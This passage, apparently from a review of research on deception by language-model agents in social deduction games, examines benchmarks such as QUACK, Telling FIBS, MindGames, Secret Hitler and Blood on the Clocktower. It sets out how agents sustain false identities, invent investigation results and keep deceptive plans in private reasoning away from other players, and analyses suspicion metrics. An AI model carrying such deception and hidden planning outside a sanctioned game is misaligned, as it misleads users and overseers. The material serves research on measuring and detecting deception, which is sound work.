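In a separate classification, Gemini labelled 98 per cent of all remarks as directives, such as a suggestion to check a particular room. On the traditional definition, lying requires a statement, so someone who only suggests something cannot lie. Outright falsehoods may therefore have been rare because the players asserted so little. The result also comes from a single model, and agents in Secret Mafia have to make claims about roles and investigations that Among Us players never need to make.

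### Checking claims against the game log

A judge who has only the words cannot tell a false alibi from a true one, but a record of where everyone was makes it possible to check. *QUACK* (Yuan, Song and colleagues, 2026) bases its scoring method on such a record. Its game puts six agents on a map of ten rooms, and the software records each agent's position at every step. Five agents are Geese with tasks to complete, and the sixth is a Duck that tries to kill them without getting caught.

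To score a discussion, GPT-5.5 first breaks each speech into separate claims, such as that a player was in a certain room or that the speaker saw somebody there. Ordinary code then reconstructs the speaker's path and what the speaker could have seen, and compares each claim with this record. It labels the claim true, false, correct except for the room, nearly right about how long something lasted, or impossible to check. People reviewed 200 claims and found the extraction and verdict correct for 199.

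Three models released in 2026 or shortly before (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7) played 270 games. The Duck had the most reason to lie, but on average 62.6 per cent of its checkable claims were true and 22.1 per cent were false. Only about 1 per cent of the false claims were near misses that distorted the truth slightly, and the rest flatly contradicted the log.

The Geese made false claims too. They were wrong in 15.1 per cent of their checkable claims about where they had been and whom they had seen. One Goose reported seeing a player alive who was already dead, and a Duck made the same kind of false report in another meeting. Yuan and colleagues call the Goose's claim a hallucination and the Duck's claim deception, so the final classification still depends on the speaker's role. Ducks run on the same models and presumably misremember things as well, so some of their "deception"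 is probably honest error. Subtracting the Geese's error rate from the Ducks' would not correct for this, because the two rates cover different kinds of claims.

The choice of claims to check also affects the measured deception rate. Yuan and colleagues repeated the first stage on 30 games with Claude Opus 4.7 in place of GPT-5.5, keeping the games and the checking code the same. The number of claims rose from 60.4 to 71.6 per game, and the Ducks' deception rate from 20.5 to 30.0 per cent. In an earlier test on 20 speeches, GPT-5.5 had found 220 of the 223 claims a person listed, but that test was evidently too small to settle what counts as a separate claim.

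For accusations, Yuan and colleagues recorded both whether the target was the Duck and what evidence the accuser had. In 45.0 per cent of cases the accuser had relevant observations of its own, and in 43.4 per cent another player had already named the target in the same meeting. The remaining 11.5 per cent had neither kind of evidence. Recording accuracy and evidence separately is useful for cases like player 4's accusation of player 3, which is wrong but may be a reasonable conclusion from what player 4 has heard.

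A game log shows what was true, but not what the speaker believed. A test that only checks statements against the log would count the prisoner in Sartre's "The Wall" as honest, because he tried to lie to his captors about where his comrade was hiding and happened to tell them the truth.

### Establishing what the speaker knew

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, label statements by what a model believes instead of what it intends. To label 163,016 conversations used to train lie detectors, they looked only for "knowing falsehoods". A response contains a knowing falsehood if it asserts at least one statement that the model, given the context it has read, believes to be false.

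The researchers accept three kinds of evidence that a model believes something. The context may clearly establish the fact, for example through a search result. The model may give a different answer once they remove a pressure or incentive to lie. Or the model may have gone through training in which it could only do well by learning the fact.

In Secret Mafia, what a player has read is often enough to show whether its false statement is a knowing falsehood. Player 5's "I am a villager" is one because it contradicts the player's opening message. "Player 3 is mafia" would also be a knowing falsehood from player 5, since that message names player 2 as its partner. When player 4 says that player 3 is mafia, it is making an honest mistake, because nothing in its messages contradicts the claim. The doctor's denial also counts as a knowing falsehood, even though the doctor is on the town side.

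This method assumes that a model believes what its context says, which may not always be true. In *QUACK*, the Geese had a running record of their own movements when they spoke and still got some of them wrong. A contradiction shows that the right information was available, but the model may have overlooked it. A model is probably less likely to overlook its role, which the opening message states plainly and which guides everything the agent does, than a detail from an earlier vote.

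Many of the conversations by Hollinsworth and colleagues also have a second question, such as whether the first answer was accurate. They label the two answers separately, which gives four combinations. Applied to a player who has just made a role claim, the labels would work like this:

| First answer | Follow-up answer | Example from Secret Mafia |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | A villager says it is a villager and confirms it |
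| Honest | Deceptive | The doctor says it is the doctor, then takes fright and says it made that up |
| Deceptive | Honest | The doctor denies its role, then admits that the denial was false |
| Deceptive | Deceptive | A mafia player says it is a villager and insists that this is true |

The doctor appears in two rows with opposite labels, whereas labelling by role would give both rows the same label. Hollinsworth and colleagues built most of these pairs from existing conversations with a known honest or deceptive answer, and used language models to filter out bad labels. They estimate that 0.74 per cent of the labels are wrong, based on a comparison with the verdicts of another model, Claude Fable 5. That model used a similar definition, so the estimate would miss errors caused by the definition itself.

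Researchers could apply this method to role claims and other statements in the MindGames dataset. A program could compare a mafia player's accusations with the list of its teammates, and a detective's reported findings with the results the detective received. A language model would still have to pick the claims out of free text, a step that *QUACK* found to be uncertain. The method would miss both Player 5's accurate remark about the vote and its silence about the killing, because Hollinsworth and colleagues deliberately exclude deception that involves no false statement.

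## What it takes to keep a false identity over a whole game

A mafia player can tell a convincing lie and still lose, because the others keep learning things afterwards. Sustained deception means keeping others convinced of something false over many turns while new evidence and questions arrive. It doesn't require many lies, since a mafia player who says "I am a villager" on the first morning and tells only the truth afterwards still deceives the others for as long as they believe it.

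A single lie has to fit what the listeners know when they hear it. A false identity also has to fit what they find out later, including things the liar cannot foresee, such as the detective's result. In Secret Mafia, a mafia player has to keep five things consistent:

- Its role claim. A player who says it is a villager on the first day and the doctor on the second has to explain the change.
- Its votes. Every vote stays on record, and the player cannot reword it later.
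- The reasons it gives. If it votes against one player for being silent and then defends another silent player, the others may wonder what the real reason was.
- Its distance from its partner. If it defends the partner and the town later catches one of them, the other comes under suspicion. If it attacks the partner, it may cost the mafia a member.
- Its pretence of not knowing, which includes seeming surprised by a death it arranged.

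### A false detective in the example game

Suppose the first night of the example game is unchanged. Players 2 and 5, the mafia, kill player 0, and player 1, the detective, finds that player 2 is mafia. But the next morning, player 5 speaks first and claims to be the detective. A detective would have checked somebody overnight, so player 5 has to invent a result. The table compares three possibilities.

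| Invented result | True? | If the town votes out player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "Player 3 is mafia" | No | Player 5's story collapses |
| "Player 2 is innocent" | No | Player 5's story collapses |
| "Player 4 is innocent" | Yes | Player 5's story is still possible |

Player 1 replies that it is the real detective and that player 2 is mafia. If only a mafia player would falsely claim to be the detective, one of the two claimants must be mafia.

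If player 5 has accused player 3, either players 2 and 5 are the mafia or players 1 and 3 are. Player 4, the villager, cannot tell which. But if the town votes out player 2 and the game continues, only the first possibility remains, so the town knows that player 5 is mafia too. Clearing player 2 leads to the same result.

Clearing player 4 works better because player 4 really is innocent. If player 5 really were the detective, the mafia would be player 1 and either player 2 or player 3. After player 2 is exposed, player 5 can still argue that players 1 and 2 were partners and that player 1 gave up player 2 to look honest. The mafia know everyone's side, so a false detective can always report a correct result and lie only about how it learned that result.

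The claim still restricts everything player 5 does. A real detective would know that its rival was lying, so player 5 has to vote against player 1. When player 2 turns out to be mafia, player 5 has to explain why it voted against the player who had correctly accused player 2. On the second night, player 5 cannot kill player 1, because the mafia kill only town players and the death would prove player 1 honest. It has to leave its most dangerous opponent alive and kill player 3 or player 4. Killing player 4 helps player 5 because it confirms player 5's earlier statement that player 4 was innocent.

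In the morning player 5 needs a second result, so it says it checked player 1 and found a mafia player. Player 1 says the same about player 5. If the doctor has not prevented the second death, one other town player is left to choose between them. Player 1's strongest argument is that it exposed a mafia player on the first day.

### Are two days long enough?

Without saves or tied votes, a game of Secret Mafia has at most two votes. *MINDGAMES* gives an expected length of 8 to 12 turns and an average of 5.3 in the released games. These figures apparently count one player's turns, since six players could hardly finish a game in five turns between them. A mafia player who reaches the second vote spends at least four turns on two kills and two votes. In a game of the expected length, that leaves four to eight turns for talking, or two to four statements a day. The average is lower because some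 players die early and because many games ended with an invalid move, after fewer than three turns on average.

A false identity is harder to keep in a longer game because each statement is another chance to make a mistake. If an agent has a 5 per cent chance of giving itself away in each statement, it gets through three statements 86 per cent of the time but eight only 66 per cent.

Secret Mafia is also hard to use for studying long deceptions because the most successful ones end early. Two mafia players who fool everyone win at the first vote, after a handful of statements. Without saves or ties, any mafia player still in the game on the second day has therefore already lost its partner. If researchers measured deception by how many days it lasted, a pair that won on the first day would score worse than a player who lost on the second.

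Deception in Secret Mafia can fairly be called sustained when a game reaches a second day, because the surviving mafia player then has to fit its story to a voting record, its partner's exposure and another death. The term overstates the deception in games that end at the first vote, as 60 per cent would if everyone voted at random.

### Leaks and lost facts

Many agents in the MindGames competition gave themselves away by leaking information. Mafia agents exposed their partners, while doctors and detectives disclosed their powers. *MINDGAMES* notes that one such leak can decide a game.

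Mossimo Ebeling built three versions of Tungsten, which came second in the Efficient division, around Qwen3-8B without training the model. The first wrote its public answer directly and often leaked its role when playing as mafia. The second wrote a private analysis in a marked block, and a program outside the model passed on only the public part. This simple remedy prevents private reasoning from reaching the other players by accident, although the model can still incriminate itself in the public part. The third version could also keep notes between turns, and it did worse than the second.

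Another team, DeceptionNet, used fixed sentence templates in the competition. A small network chose one of eight kinds of remark, such as accusing a player or claiming a role, and a program filled in the names. The team had tried to improve the network through self-play, but dropped this partly because the language model that wrote its messages leaked roles. The leaks made the training signals misleading, presumably because an agent can learn to win by spotting them without getting better at judging evidence.

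Agents also lost track of who was alive. In the 882 games of Stage II, the organisers counted 45 attempts to protect dead players and 399 other invalid moves. They attribute both to agents acting on outdated information about the game. A mafia agent with the same weakness may forget which role it has claimed or whom it said it trusted.

Several teams responded by keeping track of the game separately from deciding what to say. Awu split its agent, built on GPT-5-mini, into two parts. One part estimated everyone's role from the discussion, votes and eliminations, and the other chose a strategy and wrote the message. The agent made no invalid moves, and its win rate as mafia rose from 25.0 per cent with minimal prompts to 62.5 per cent. These percentages fit a test of 20 games, eight of them as mafia. If so, the rise was from two wins to five and may have been luck.

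### Why memory made a small model worse

RLGaming won the Efficient division with an agent also built on Qwen3-8B. It added improvements one at a time and measured the win rate after each. *MINDGAMES* reports only percentages, but all four are consistent with 60 games per version, and the last column shows how many wins each percentage would then represent.

| Version | Win rate | Wins out of 60 |
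|---|---|---|
| Base model | 21.7% | 13 |
| Better prompts | 25.0% | 15 |
| Memory and deduction added | 16.7% | 10 |
| Training on a stronger model's games | 45.0% | 27 |

The better prompts forbade the agent to reveal its identity or repeat itself. When the agent was mafia, they also told it to mislead the other players without implicating its partner. They included its earlier public statements so that it could stay consistent with them.

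The memory layer then had the model compress new statements into one to three sentences and write a one-line guess about each player's role. On later turns, the agent read these notes along with the game.

The organisers attribute the drop to models writing unreliable notes and using them poorly when they haven't been trained to work this way. A short summary can easily lose the reason for a suspicion. If the model notes "player 3 is probably mafia" after a weak argument, it may treat the guess as fact a turn later and build on it. A mafia agent must also keep notes on what it knows separate from notes on what it has pretended to believe.

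For the last version, RLGaming trained the model on more than 10,000 examples from over 100 games played by gpt-oss-120B, a much larger open-weight model from OpenAI. The examples showed it how to use the notes, among other things. But the team did not report results for a trained version without memory, so it is unclear whether memory contributed to the 45.0 per cent.

If each version did play 60 games, the fall from 15 wins to 10 could easily be chance, but the rise to 27 almost certainly was not. The harm from memory is more believable because Tungsten also found it in an evaluation based on 434 games. RLGaming's four figures don't separate mafia games from town games, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from better deception.

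### Reluctance to lie

Several MindGames teams reported that their models were reluctant to lie outright as mafia. *MINDGAMES* attributes this to a preference for truthfulness learned through reinforcement learning from human feedback, training that rewards answers people rate highly. Milkowski and Weninger gave a similar explanation for the vague answers in their Among Us games.

A low score in Secret Mafia is hard to interpret. Suppose player 5 is mafia, and when player 4 asks about its role, it replies that everyone should concentrate on the evidence. The others find this evasive and vote player 5 out. Player 5 loses whether it could not think of a convincing lie or thought of one and declined to use it.

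Researchers can test whether a model is unwilling to lie or unable to lie well by changing only its instructions. If a few lines explaining that lying is part of the game greatly improve its results as mafia, it already had much of the ability. RLGaming's better prompts added only about two wins in 60 games, but they changed several things at once, and the figure includes town roles. The effect of further training is harder to interpret, because a model trained on another model's mafia games may become both more willing to lie and better at it.

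Reluctance to lie can also affect comparisons between models. A model that refuses to lie in a game might rank below a less capable model that lies freely, and a later version might rank higher only because its developers had relaxed its training against lying.

### Measuring how long a false identity lasts

To follow a deception through a whole game, researchers have to ask repeatedly what the other players believe. *Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game* (Bauer, 2026) did this with the board game Secret Hitler. In the five-player version, three liberals face a fascist and Hitler, who know each other's roles. Each round, a president proposes a chancellor and everyone votes on the pair. If the vote passes, the president draws three policy cards and secretly discards one, and the chancellor enacts one of the remaining two.

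The liberals win by enacting five liberal policies or killing Hitler. The fascists win by enacting six of their own, or by getting Hitler elected chancellor once three fascist policies are in force. Since the draw is random and hidden, a fascist who enacts a fascist policy can blame the cards.

Bauer's Deception Retention Rate measures how often a player on the fascist side remains undetected:

DRR = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_N) / N

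A player's rate is the average score of the guesses about their role, which are collected after each round. A guess of "liberal" or "unknown" scores 1, and a correct guess scores 0. Mistaking the fascist for Hitler, or the reverse, scores 0.5 because the guess names the right side. If the four guesses about a fascist are "unknown", "liberal", "Hitler" and "fascist", the fascist's rate is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0)/4, or 62.5 per cent.

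Counting "unknown" as a success inflates the early scores. Before anyone has done much, the sensible answer is "unknown" for every player, so a fascist starts with a high success rate without having deceived anybody. Some of the later decline may occur only because the judge has become more willing to guess. Asking the same question about liberals would show how often the judge suspects an innocent player.

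The paper is also inconsistent about who makes the guesses. Its methods section assigns them to the other players, but its results section describes a separate judge, Llama 3.3 70B, which reads the player's messages and actions. Llama was also one of the five models tested, and it identified Hitler only 5.5 per cent of the time when playing as a liberal, so a poor disguise can still score well with it as the judge.

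The other models were Gemma 3 in two sizes, Qwen 3 32B and R1 Distill 70B. Each played at least 100 games against four simple rule-following bots, with a language model writing the bots' chat messages. The retention rate fell during the game for all five models. The two reasoning models, Qwen 3 and R1 Distill, did worse than the others, although they were the best at identifying other players' roles. Their private reasoning sometimes appeared in the chat, in some cases because a length limit had cut it off before its end marker. Bauer suggests that weaker models sometimes hide better because they say less.

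In a separate test, asking Llama 3.3 70B to reason before each action lowered its win rate as a fascist by 23.3 percentage points, from 55.2 per cent. Leaks are unlikely to explain the drop, because the instruction did not apply to chat messages. Memory alone raised the win rate by only 1.2 points, so the harm seen in the 8-billion-parameter agents does not seem to extend to this larger model.

Bauer concludes that models are poor at sustaining deception, but their win rates depend heavily on the role. As Hitler, the models won 79.5 to 97.0 per cent of their games, compared with 54.5 per cent for experienced human players. Hitler mostly has to behave like an agreeable liberal until the other players elect him, which means keeping a false identity for the whole game. As the ordinary fascist, who has to steer the group more actively, the models won 24.1 to 59.3 per cent, compared with 57.7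 per cent for people. The comparison with people is rough because the models played against bots and the people played against each other.

The models' games were roughly 40 per cent shorter than human ones, averaging 7.6 to 8.4 rounds against 12.9. The paper also attributes this to failed deception, but game length is poor evidence for that. The averages include games in which the model was a liberal, and the human games mostly had seven players instead of five. The models also approved 55 to 95 per cent of proposed governments, compared with 53 per cent for people, which speeds the game up. Most important, 56 to 68 per cent of the models' games ended with Hitler's election, a win for the fascist side, and a game can be short because the deception worked, as in Secret Mafia.

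### Newer models in Blood on the Clocktower

Bauer tested open-weight models from 2024 and 2025 and found that "current architectures remain ineffective at complex, multi-turn manipulation". Stronger models were already doing better. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 won 96.7 per cent of its games in a Werewolf benchmark by the French startup Foaster.ai and was notably effective at deceiving villagers over several rounds. Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* describes the set-up as a simple version of the game.

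In November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published results from Blood on the Clocktower, a more complicated relative of Mafia. Every player has a special role, and the evil players know who their teammates are. One of them, the Demon, kills at night, and the good team has to find and execute it. Patel (2026) explains in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* that the evil team has to invent a story that fits the information already shared and prepare for whatever comes out later.

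Patel ran 386 games at a cost of about $20,000. In each game, all the good players were copies of one model and all the evil players were copies of another. The models received Elo ratings, in which the gap between two players predicts how often the stronger one will win. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, came first, about 430 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. With that gap, Astra would be expected to win about 92 per cent of games between the two.

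In one game, GPT-6 Astra played evil against Claude Opus 5.5. The Demon claimed to be the Investigator, a good role that receives clues about who is evil. A teammate whose power worked even after death privately suggested that the Demon accuse it. "I'm expendable," it wrote, adding that another player might be able to confirm its role afterwards. The good team executed the teammate, and a player whose power revealed the roles of the executed announced that the teammate had been evil. The Demon became the most trusted player and survived to win.

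The trick resembles player 5's claim that player 4 is innocent. Both false investigators report something true about another player, so later evidence confirms it and makes the false role more believable. But the evil team in Patel's game also planned for the confirmation and gave up one of its own members to get it.

In the second game, Claude Opus 5.5 played evil against Claude Opus 4.6. One of the good players was the Saint, and evil wins immediately if the others execute the Saint. The good team had correctly identified the Demon, but an evil teammate knew that it would become the new Demon if the old one died, and that the others would have no way of telling. It joined the calls to execute the Demon and proposed a test in which, if the game continued afterwards, they would conclude that the Saint had been lying and execute it the next day. The Saint accepted, and the condemned Demon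 used its last words to support the test. The evil team knew in advance that the game would continue, so the test the good team had agreed to would incriminate an innocent player.

These games supersede Bauer's general conclusion about multi-turn manipulation. They also show that the reluctance to lie reported by the MindGames teams no longer holds for leading models in general, since Astra's Demon openly claimed a false role and kept up the claim until it won. In both games, the evil players planned in private messages or reasoning and kept those plans out of the public discussion. But Patel chose the games because they were impressive, so they do not show how often such plans work. They also provide no evidence about whether an 8-billion-parameter model can use its own notes.

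The ratings combine skill at lying with skill at catching liars. *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar* (Blanco, 2026), a Spanish-language summary of the benchmark, attributes OpenAI's lead to playing on the good side, where its models are more sceptical of isolated evidence. As liars, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are almost equal. Part of Astra's 430-point lead over Opus 4.6 may therefore come from being harder to fool. Clocktower Radio, a separate leaderboard for the same game, avoids this problem by listing each model's win rates as good and as evil separately.

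## Suspicion, and how players' beliefs are measured

Separate win rates for the two sides show whether a model does better at lying or at catching liars, but not when or why the other players stopped believing a liar. To learn that, researchers have to track suspicion, the probability one player assigns to another being mafia, during the game.

### How an accusation should change suspicion

On the first morning of the example game, player 4, a villager, has a suspicion of 1/2 for each of the other four survivors. The four figures have to add up to two because there are two mafia, so if suspicion of one player falls, suspicion of somebody else has to rise.

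Suppose one of the four, A, now accuses another, B, without giving evidence. Player 4 has to consider how likely A would be to do this in each possible case. The likelihoods below are invented.

| Who is mafia | Chance before the accusation | Likelihood that A accuses B | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1/6 | 0.05 | 0.008 |
| A and one of the other two | 1/3 | 0.4 | 0.133 |
| B and one of the other two | 1/3 | 0.3 | 0.100 |
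| Neither A nor B | 1/6 | 0.2 | 0.033 |

Player 4 updates its suspicion of A by adding the products for the two cases in which A is mafia and dividing the sum by the column total, 0.275. The result is about 52 per cent. The same calculation for B gives 39 per cent.

The accusation has therefore made A look more suspicious and B less so. In this example, a mafia player readily accuses an innocent one because it needs the town to vote for somebody else. An honest player has little to go on this early, and accuses a mafia player only slightly more often than an innocent one (0.3 versus 0.2). The accusation is therefore stronger evidence against A than against B.

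The result reverses if honest players are good at spotting the mafia. With 0.6 in place of 0.3, suspicion of A falls to 38 per cent and suspicion of B rises to 56 per cent. For values between 0.325 and 0.475, suspicion of both falls and the two silent players become the main suspects. This is because mafia partners rarely accuse each other, so the accusation makes it less likely that A and B are the pair. If they are not, at least one of the silent players must be mafia.

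A listener therefore cannot tell from the accusation alone whom to suspect. It also needs to know roughly how often mafia and town players make accusations, which varies between groups of players.

### Questions, votes and outside judges

The most direct way to measure suspicion is to ask each player in private, at fixed points in the game, how likely it thinks every other player is to be mafia. Asking before and after a discussion shows how much the discussion changed players' suspicions. But a model may state a probability that has little to do with how it votes, and a mafia player may keep pretending to be innocent even in its private answers. The questions can also affect the game. An agent asked to rank its suspects may think harder about them, and if its answers stay in its context, it may try to be consistent with them. Agarwal and colleagues raised a similar concern about asking agents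 whether they had just lied.

Votes are already in the game log and have consequences for the voter, but they contain less information. A vote doesn't show whether the voter was 51 or 95 per cent sure, and its target may not be the voter's main suspect. If player 4 suspects player 5 most but sees players 1 and 3 voting for player 2, it has good reason to join them, because a split vote could let the two mafia choose who is eliminated. Mafia votes reveal nothing about suspicion, since the mafia already know everyone's role.

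A third possibility is to have an outside judge read the transcript and guess the roles. The judge cannot disturb the game, and researchers can use the same judge for games between people and games between models. But the judge may be fooled when the players are not, or the reverse. In Bauer's Secret Hitler study, for example, the judge was poor at identifying Hitler.

### Scoring a stated belief

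Once researchers have a player's stated suspicions, they can compare them with the real roles. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth:

Brier score = [(b₁ − y₁)² + … + (bₙ − yₙ)²] / n

Here bⱼ is the suspicion of player j, and yⱼ is 1 if that player is mafia and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. Before the accusation, player 4 gives everyone 1/2 and scores 0.25. After the accusation, in the version where honest players are good at spotting the mafia, player 4 scores 0.21 if B is mafia and A is innocent, but 0.30 if A is mafia and B is innocent.

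Because the errors are squared, players can expect the best score by reporting what they really think. A player who is 70 per cent sure about a suspect can expect a score of 0.21 if it says 0.7 and 0.30 if it exaggerates and says 1, where lower is better.

A player is well calibrated if about 70 per cent of the players it rates as 70 per cent likely to be mafia are mafia, and likewise for other probabilities. Researchers usually measure this with the expected calibration error, which they calculate by sorting predictions into bins and averaging the gap between the stated probability and the actual frequency. Player 4 would be perfectly calibrated if it gave all four suspects a probability of 1/2 every time, but those predictions wouldn't help it identify the mafia.

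For this reason Brier scores need a chance baseline, just as win rates do. If a share p of the other players are mafia, a player that gives every other player a probability p of being mafia scores p(1 − p). A player has learned something only if it scores lower than that.

### How models respond to accusations

In *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how accusations change suspicion of both the accuser and the accused. They generated 200 seven-player games of Werewolf between language-model agents. Claude Opus 4.6 marked 1,224 messages in which one player expressed suspicion of another or directly accused them. On a sample of 150 messages, its labels matched those of two researchers 96 per cent of the time.

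For each message, the researchers chose one or two surviving players on the village side. The model under test read everything that player had seen and rated the accuser and the target from −3 (strongly village) to +3 (strongly wolf). It then read the message and its own earlier ratings, and reported how far each rating had moved. The researchers tested forty configurations of open-weight models with between 1 and 120 billion parameters.

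On average, an accusation made players more suspicious of the target and less suspicious of the accuser. A direct accusation by a villager moved the target 0.98 points towards wolf and the accuser 0.51 points towards village. A direct accusation by a wolf moved them 0.74 and 0.34 points in the same directions. The models behaved more like player 4 in the second version of the example, where an accusation makes the accuser look honest.

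The next table groups the messages by how much the model trusted the accuser beforehand. It combines suspicions and direct accusations. Positive numbers mean more suspicion.

| Accuser | Models | Change for target | Change for accuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted villager | All | +0.94 | −0.51 |
| Trusted wolf | All | +0.96 | −0.52 |
| Distrusted villager | 30 billion parameters or more | +0.10 | +0.39 |
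| Distrusted wolf | 30 billion parameters or more | −0.12 | +0.47 |
| Distrusted wolf | 4 billion parameters or fewer | +0.30 | −0.56 |

Yang and colleagues criticise the models for accepting accusations from trusted wolves as readily as from trusted villagers. But a listener cannot see which side an accuser is on and should treat accusations from equally trusted players alike, so the mistake was to trust the wolf in the first place.

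When a distrusted wolf accused somebody, the smallest models became less suspicious of it, while the largest became more suspicious, as a careful listener might. The largest models reacted almost the same way to distrusted villagers, though, so an honest player under suspicion can make things worse by accusing someone. In Secret Mafia, this could happen to a real detective after a mafia player has discredited it.

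The size of these shifts is less certain than their direction. The researchers acknowledge that showing a model its earlier rating may keep it close to that rating. They also asked for the change directly instead of asking for a second, independent rating. Ratings on a seven-point scale are not probabilities, so nobody can use them to check whether a shift was as large as it should have been. The researchers also did not test the leading closed models.

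### AmongUs-X: asking before and after each meeting

In a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, Mirakhor (2026) questioned the players directly. The thesis introduces AmongUs-X, a text version of Among Us with five to seven players, including one or two impostors. Mirakhor ran 8,718 games with 21 models from seven families (21 families, according to the abstract). Copies of one model played both sides in 1,920 games, and two different models played against each other in the other 6,798.

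At every meeting, each living player privately gave a probability that each other player was an impostor, once before the discussion and again after it, just before the vote. For the 11 open-weight models, Mirakhor also asked "Is j the Impostor?", where j is a player, and recorded how much probability the model put on "Yes" as its next word. Both methods gave the same main suspect, but the stated probabilities were more often close to 0 or 1.

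Mirakhor computes eight measures from these answers and the game log. They include how accurate crewmates' suspicions are, how much a discussion changes a listener's beliefs, whether a side agrees on whom to vote for, and whether players' alibis match where they were. The deception measure is the crewmates' average suspicion of an impostor before the discussion minus their average suspicion afterwards, so a positive result means that they suspected the impostor less after the meeting.

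No model had a positive average when playing against copies of itself. The averages ranged from −0.005 for a small DeepSeek model to −0.167 for Gemma-4-31B, with GPT-5.4 at −0.020 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at −0.112. Mirakhor concludes that "detection is solved but deception is not", and that impostors win by killing efficiently and surviving, without deceiving anyone.

The negative sign is weaker evidence than it looks, because no impostor could expect a positive result against listeners who update correctly. Suppose such a listener starts with a suspicion of 0.5 and, after the discussion, ends at 0.6 half the time and at 0.4 the other half. Because the listener is well calibrated, 60 per cent of the players it rates at 0.6 are impostors. An impostor therefore ends at 0.6 with probability 0.6 and at 0.4 with probability 0.4, for an average of 0.52, which is above the starting 0.5. The best result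 an impostor can expect against such listeners is zero, when the discussion reveals nothing about the impostor's role, and a model at −0.005 was very close to that.

The measure also reflects the whole discussion, not just what the impostor said. If a witness reports a killing, suspicion of the killer rises however well the killer lies. The software also helped impostors lie and listeners detect lies, so the results don't describe unaided models. It compared players' claims with the game log and showed listeners the words "LIE DETECTED" when a claim was false. It offered impostors a choice of three prepared lies, and it made players rewrite statements that broke its rules. With these rewrites, the share of impostor statements containing a deceptive alibi rose from 17.8 to 54.6 per cent.

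Testing the claim that detection is solved also requires a chance baseline. Mirakhor reports accuracy as 1 minus the Brier score, so higher is better. The table compares the average scores with the score a crewmate would get at the start of a game by giving everyone the same probability.

| Players | Equal suspicion of everyone | Average of 21 models |
|---|---|---|
| 4 crewmates, 1 impostor | 0.813 | 0.871 |
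| 5 crewmates, 1 impostor | 0.840 | 0.883 |
| 4 crewmates, 2 impostors | 0.760 | 0.749 |
| 5 crewmates, 2 impostors | 0.778 | 0.776 |

The baseline changes by a few hundredths as players die, but the pattern stays the same. With one impostor, crewmates did somewhat better than equal suspicion. With two, as in Secret Mafia, they did no better on average than someone who knew only how many impostors there were and suspected everyone equally.

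The calibration results fit this. When different models played each other, their stated suspicions had a very low expected calibration error of 0.005 to 0.018. But always giving the same probability would have scored about 0.022, so the low error reflects honest uncertainty more than skill. In games between copies of one model, the error rose to between 0.05 and 0.11 for stated probabilities, and to between 0.22 and 0.42 for the yes-or-no question. Mirakhor attributes this to small samples. However, with up to 9,000 predictions per model spread over 15 bins, random errors should be only a few hundredths, so something else must have contributed.

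AmongUs-X is more convincing as a comparison between models. Across 20 models, those with more accurate suspicions won more often as crewmates (a correlation of 0.81). A model's success at keeping suspicion of itself low correlated only weakly with its win rate as an impostor (0.22).

### Giving agents a ready-made estimate

If agents are bad at keeping track of suspicion, a program could do it for them. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, tried this in nine-player Werewolf with three wolves, three villagers, a seer, a hunter and a witch, who can save one player and poison another. All agents ran on the same DeepSeek model. For each player, the program kept a probability for every role that every other player might hold, and updated it after claims, votes and deaths:

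logit(new belief) = logit(old belief) + w × d × c

The logit of a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The weight w depends on the kind of event, d is the direction of the evidence, and c is how credible the player finds the source. For example, if an accusation from a fully credible player adds 0.4 to the logit, it raises a suspicion of 50 per cent to about 60 per cent. The same accusation from a player with half the credibility adds 0.2, raising it to about 55 per cent. The researchers set the values by hand, so the result is a rule of thumb and not an exact application of Bayes' rule.

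Agents played 200 games without seeing these beliefs and 200 with them, paired by random seed. The good side's win rate rose from 20.5 to 39.0 per cent when agents saw the beliefs. The good side won only the game with the beliefs in 58 pairs and only the game without them in 21, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The reason for this is much less clear. Agents acted against the program's top suspect only 21 per cent of the time. That figure understates how much the good side relied on the beliefs, because it includes wolves, whose top suspects are their own partners. When only the good side saw the beliefs, the figure was 37 per cent, so most actions were still aimed at someone else.

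The beliefs also gave the good side little information about who the wolves were. In the games where only the good side received them, average suspicion was only 4.3 percentage points higher for real wolves than for other players. The Brier score of 0.160 for the main set of games again includes the wolves' beliefs. If the three wolves knew every role and the six good players gave everyone the same 3/8 chance of being a wolf, the average over all nine would be slightly better, at about 0.156.

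Gao and colleagues also point out that the good side won more often when only the wolves received beliefs (31.3 per cent of games) than when only the good side did (25.3 per cent). If beliefs helped whoever read them, the good side should have won more often when it was the one receiving them. With 150 games in each condition, however, the difference is between 47 wins and 38, which could easily be luck.

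One visible change in behaviour was that witches who saw the beliefs used their poison in 11 games instead of 29 and hit a good player 4 times instead of 22. But 18 fewer wrong poisonings cannot account for all 37 extra wins, even if each one would have made the good side lose. The prompt may also have mattered, because agents without beliefs were given the prompt written for agents with them, with the belief contents removed. Telling agents more firmly to follow the top suspect did not help. The match rose only from 25 to 28 per cent, and the win rate fell from 41.2 to 36.2 per cent, which could easily be due to chance with 80 games in each condition.

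Probabilities in an agent's prompt can change how a game goes even when the agent mostly doesn't follow them. Researchers who measure suspicion by questioning players during a game should therefore keep the answers out of later prompts and run some games without questions for comparison.

*Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad et al., 2025) describes GRAIL, an agent for the related game Avalon. A probability model estimates which side each player is likely to be on, and the language model only interprets what others say and writes the agent's own messages. Unlike in the Werewolf experiment, the agent's choices depend on these calculated beliefs by design. GRAIL was competitive with much larger reasoning models and won 67 per cent of its games in a controlled study with human opponents.

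### Two MindGames agents that improved as townspeople

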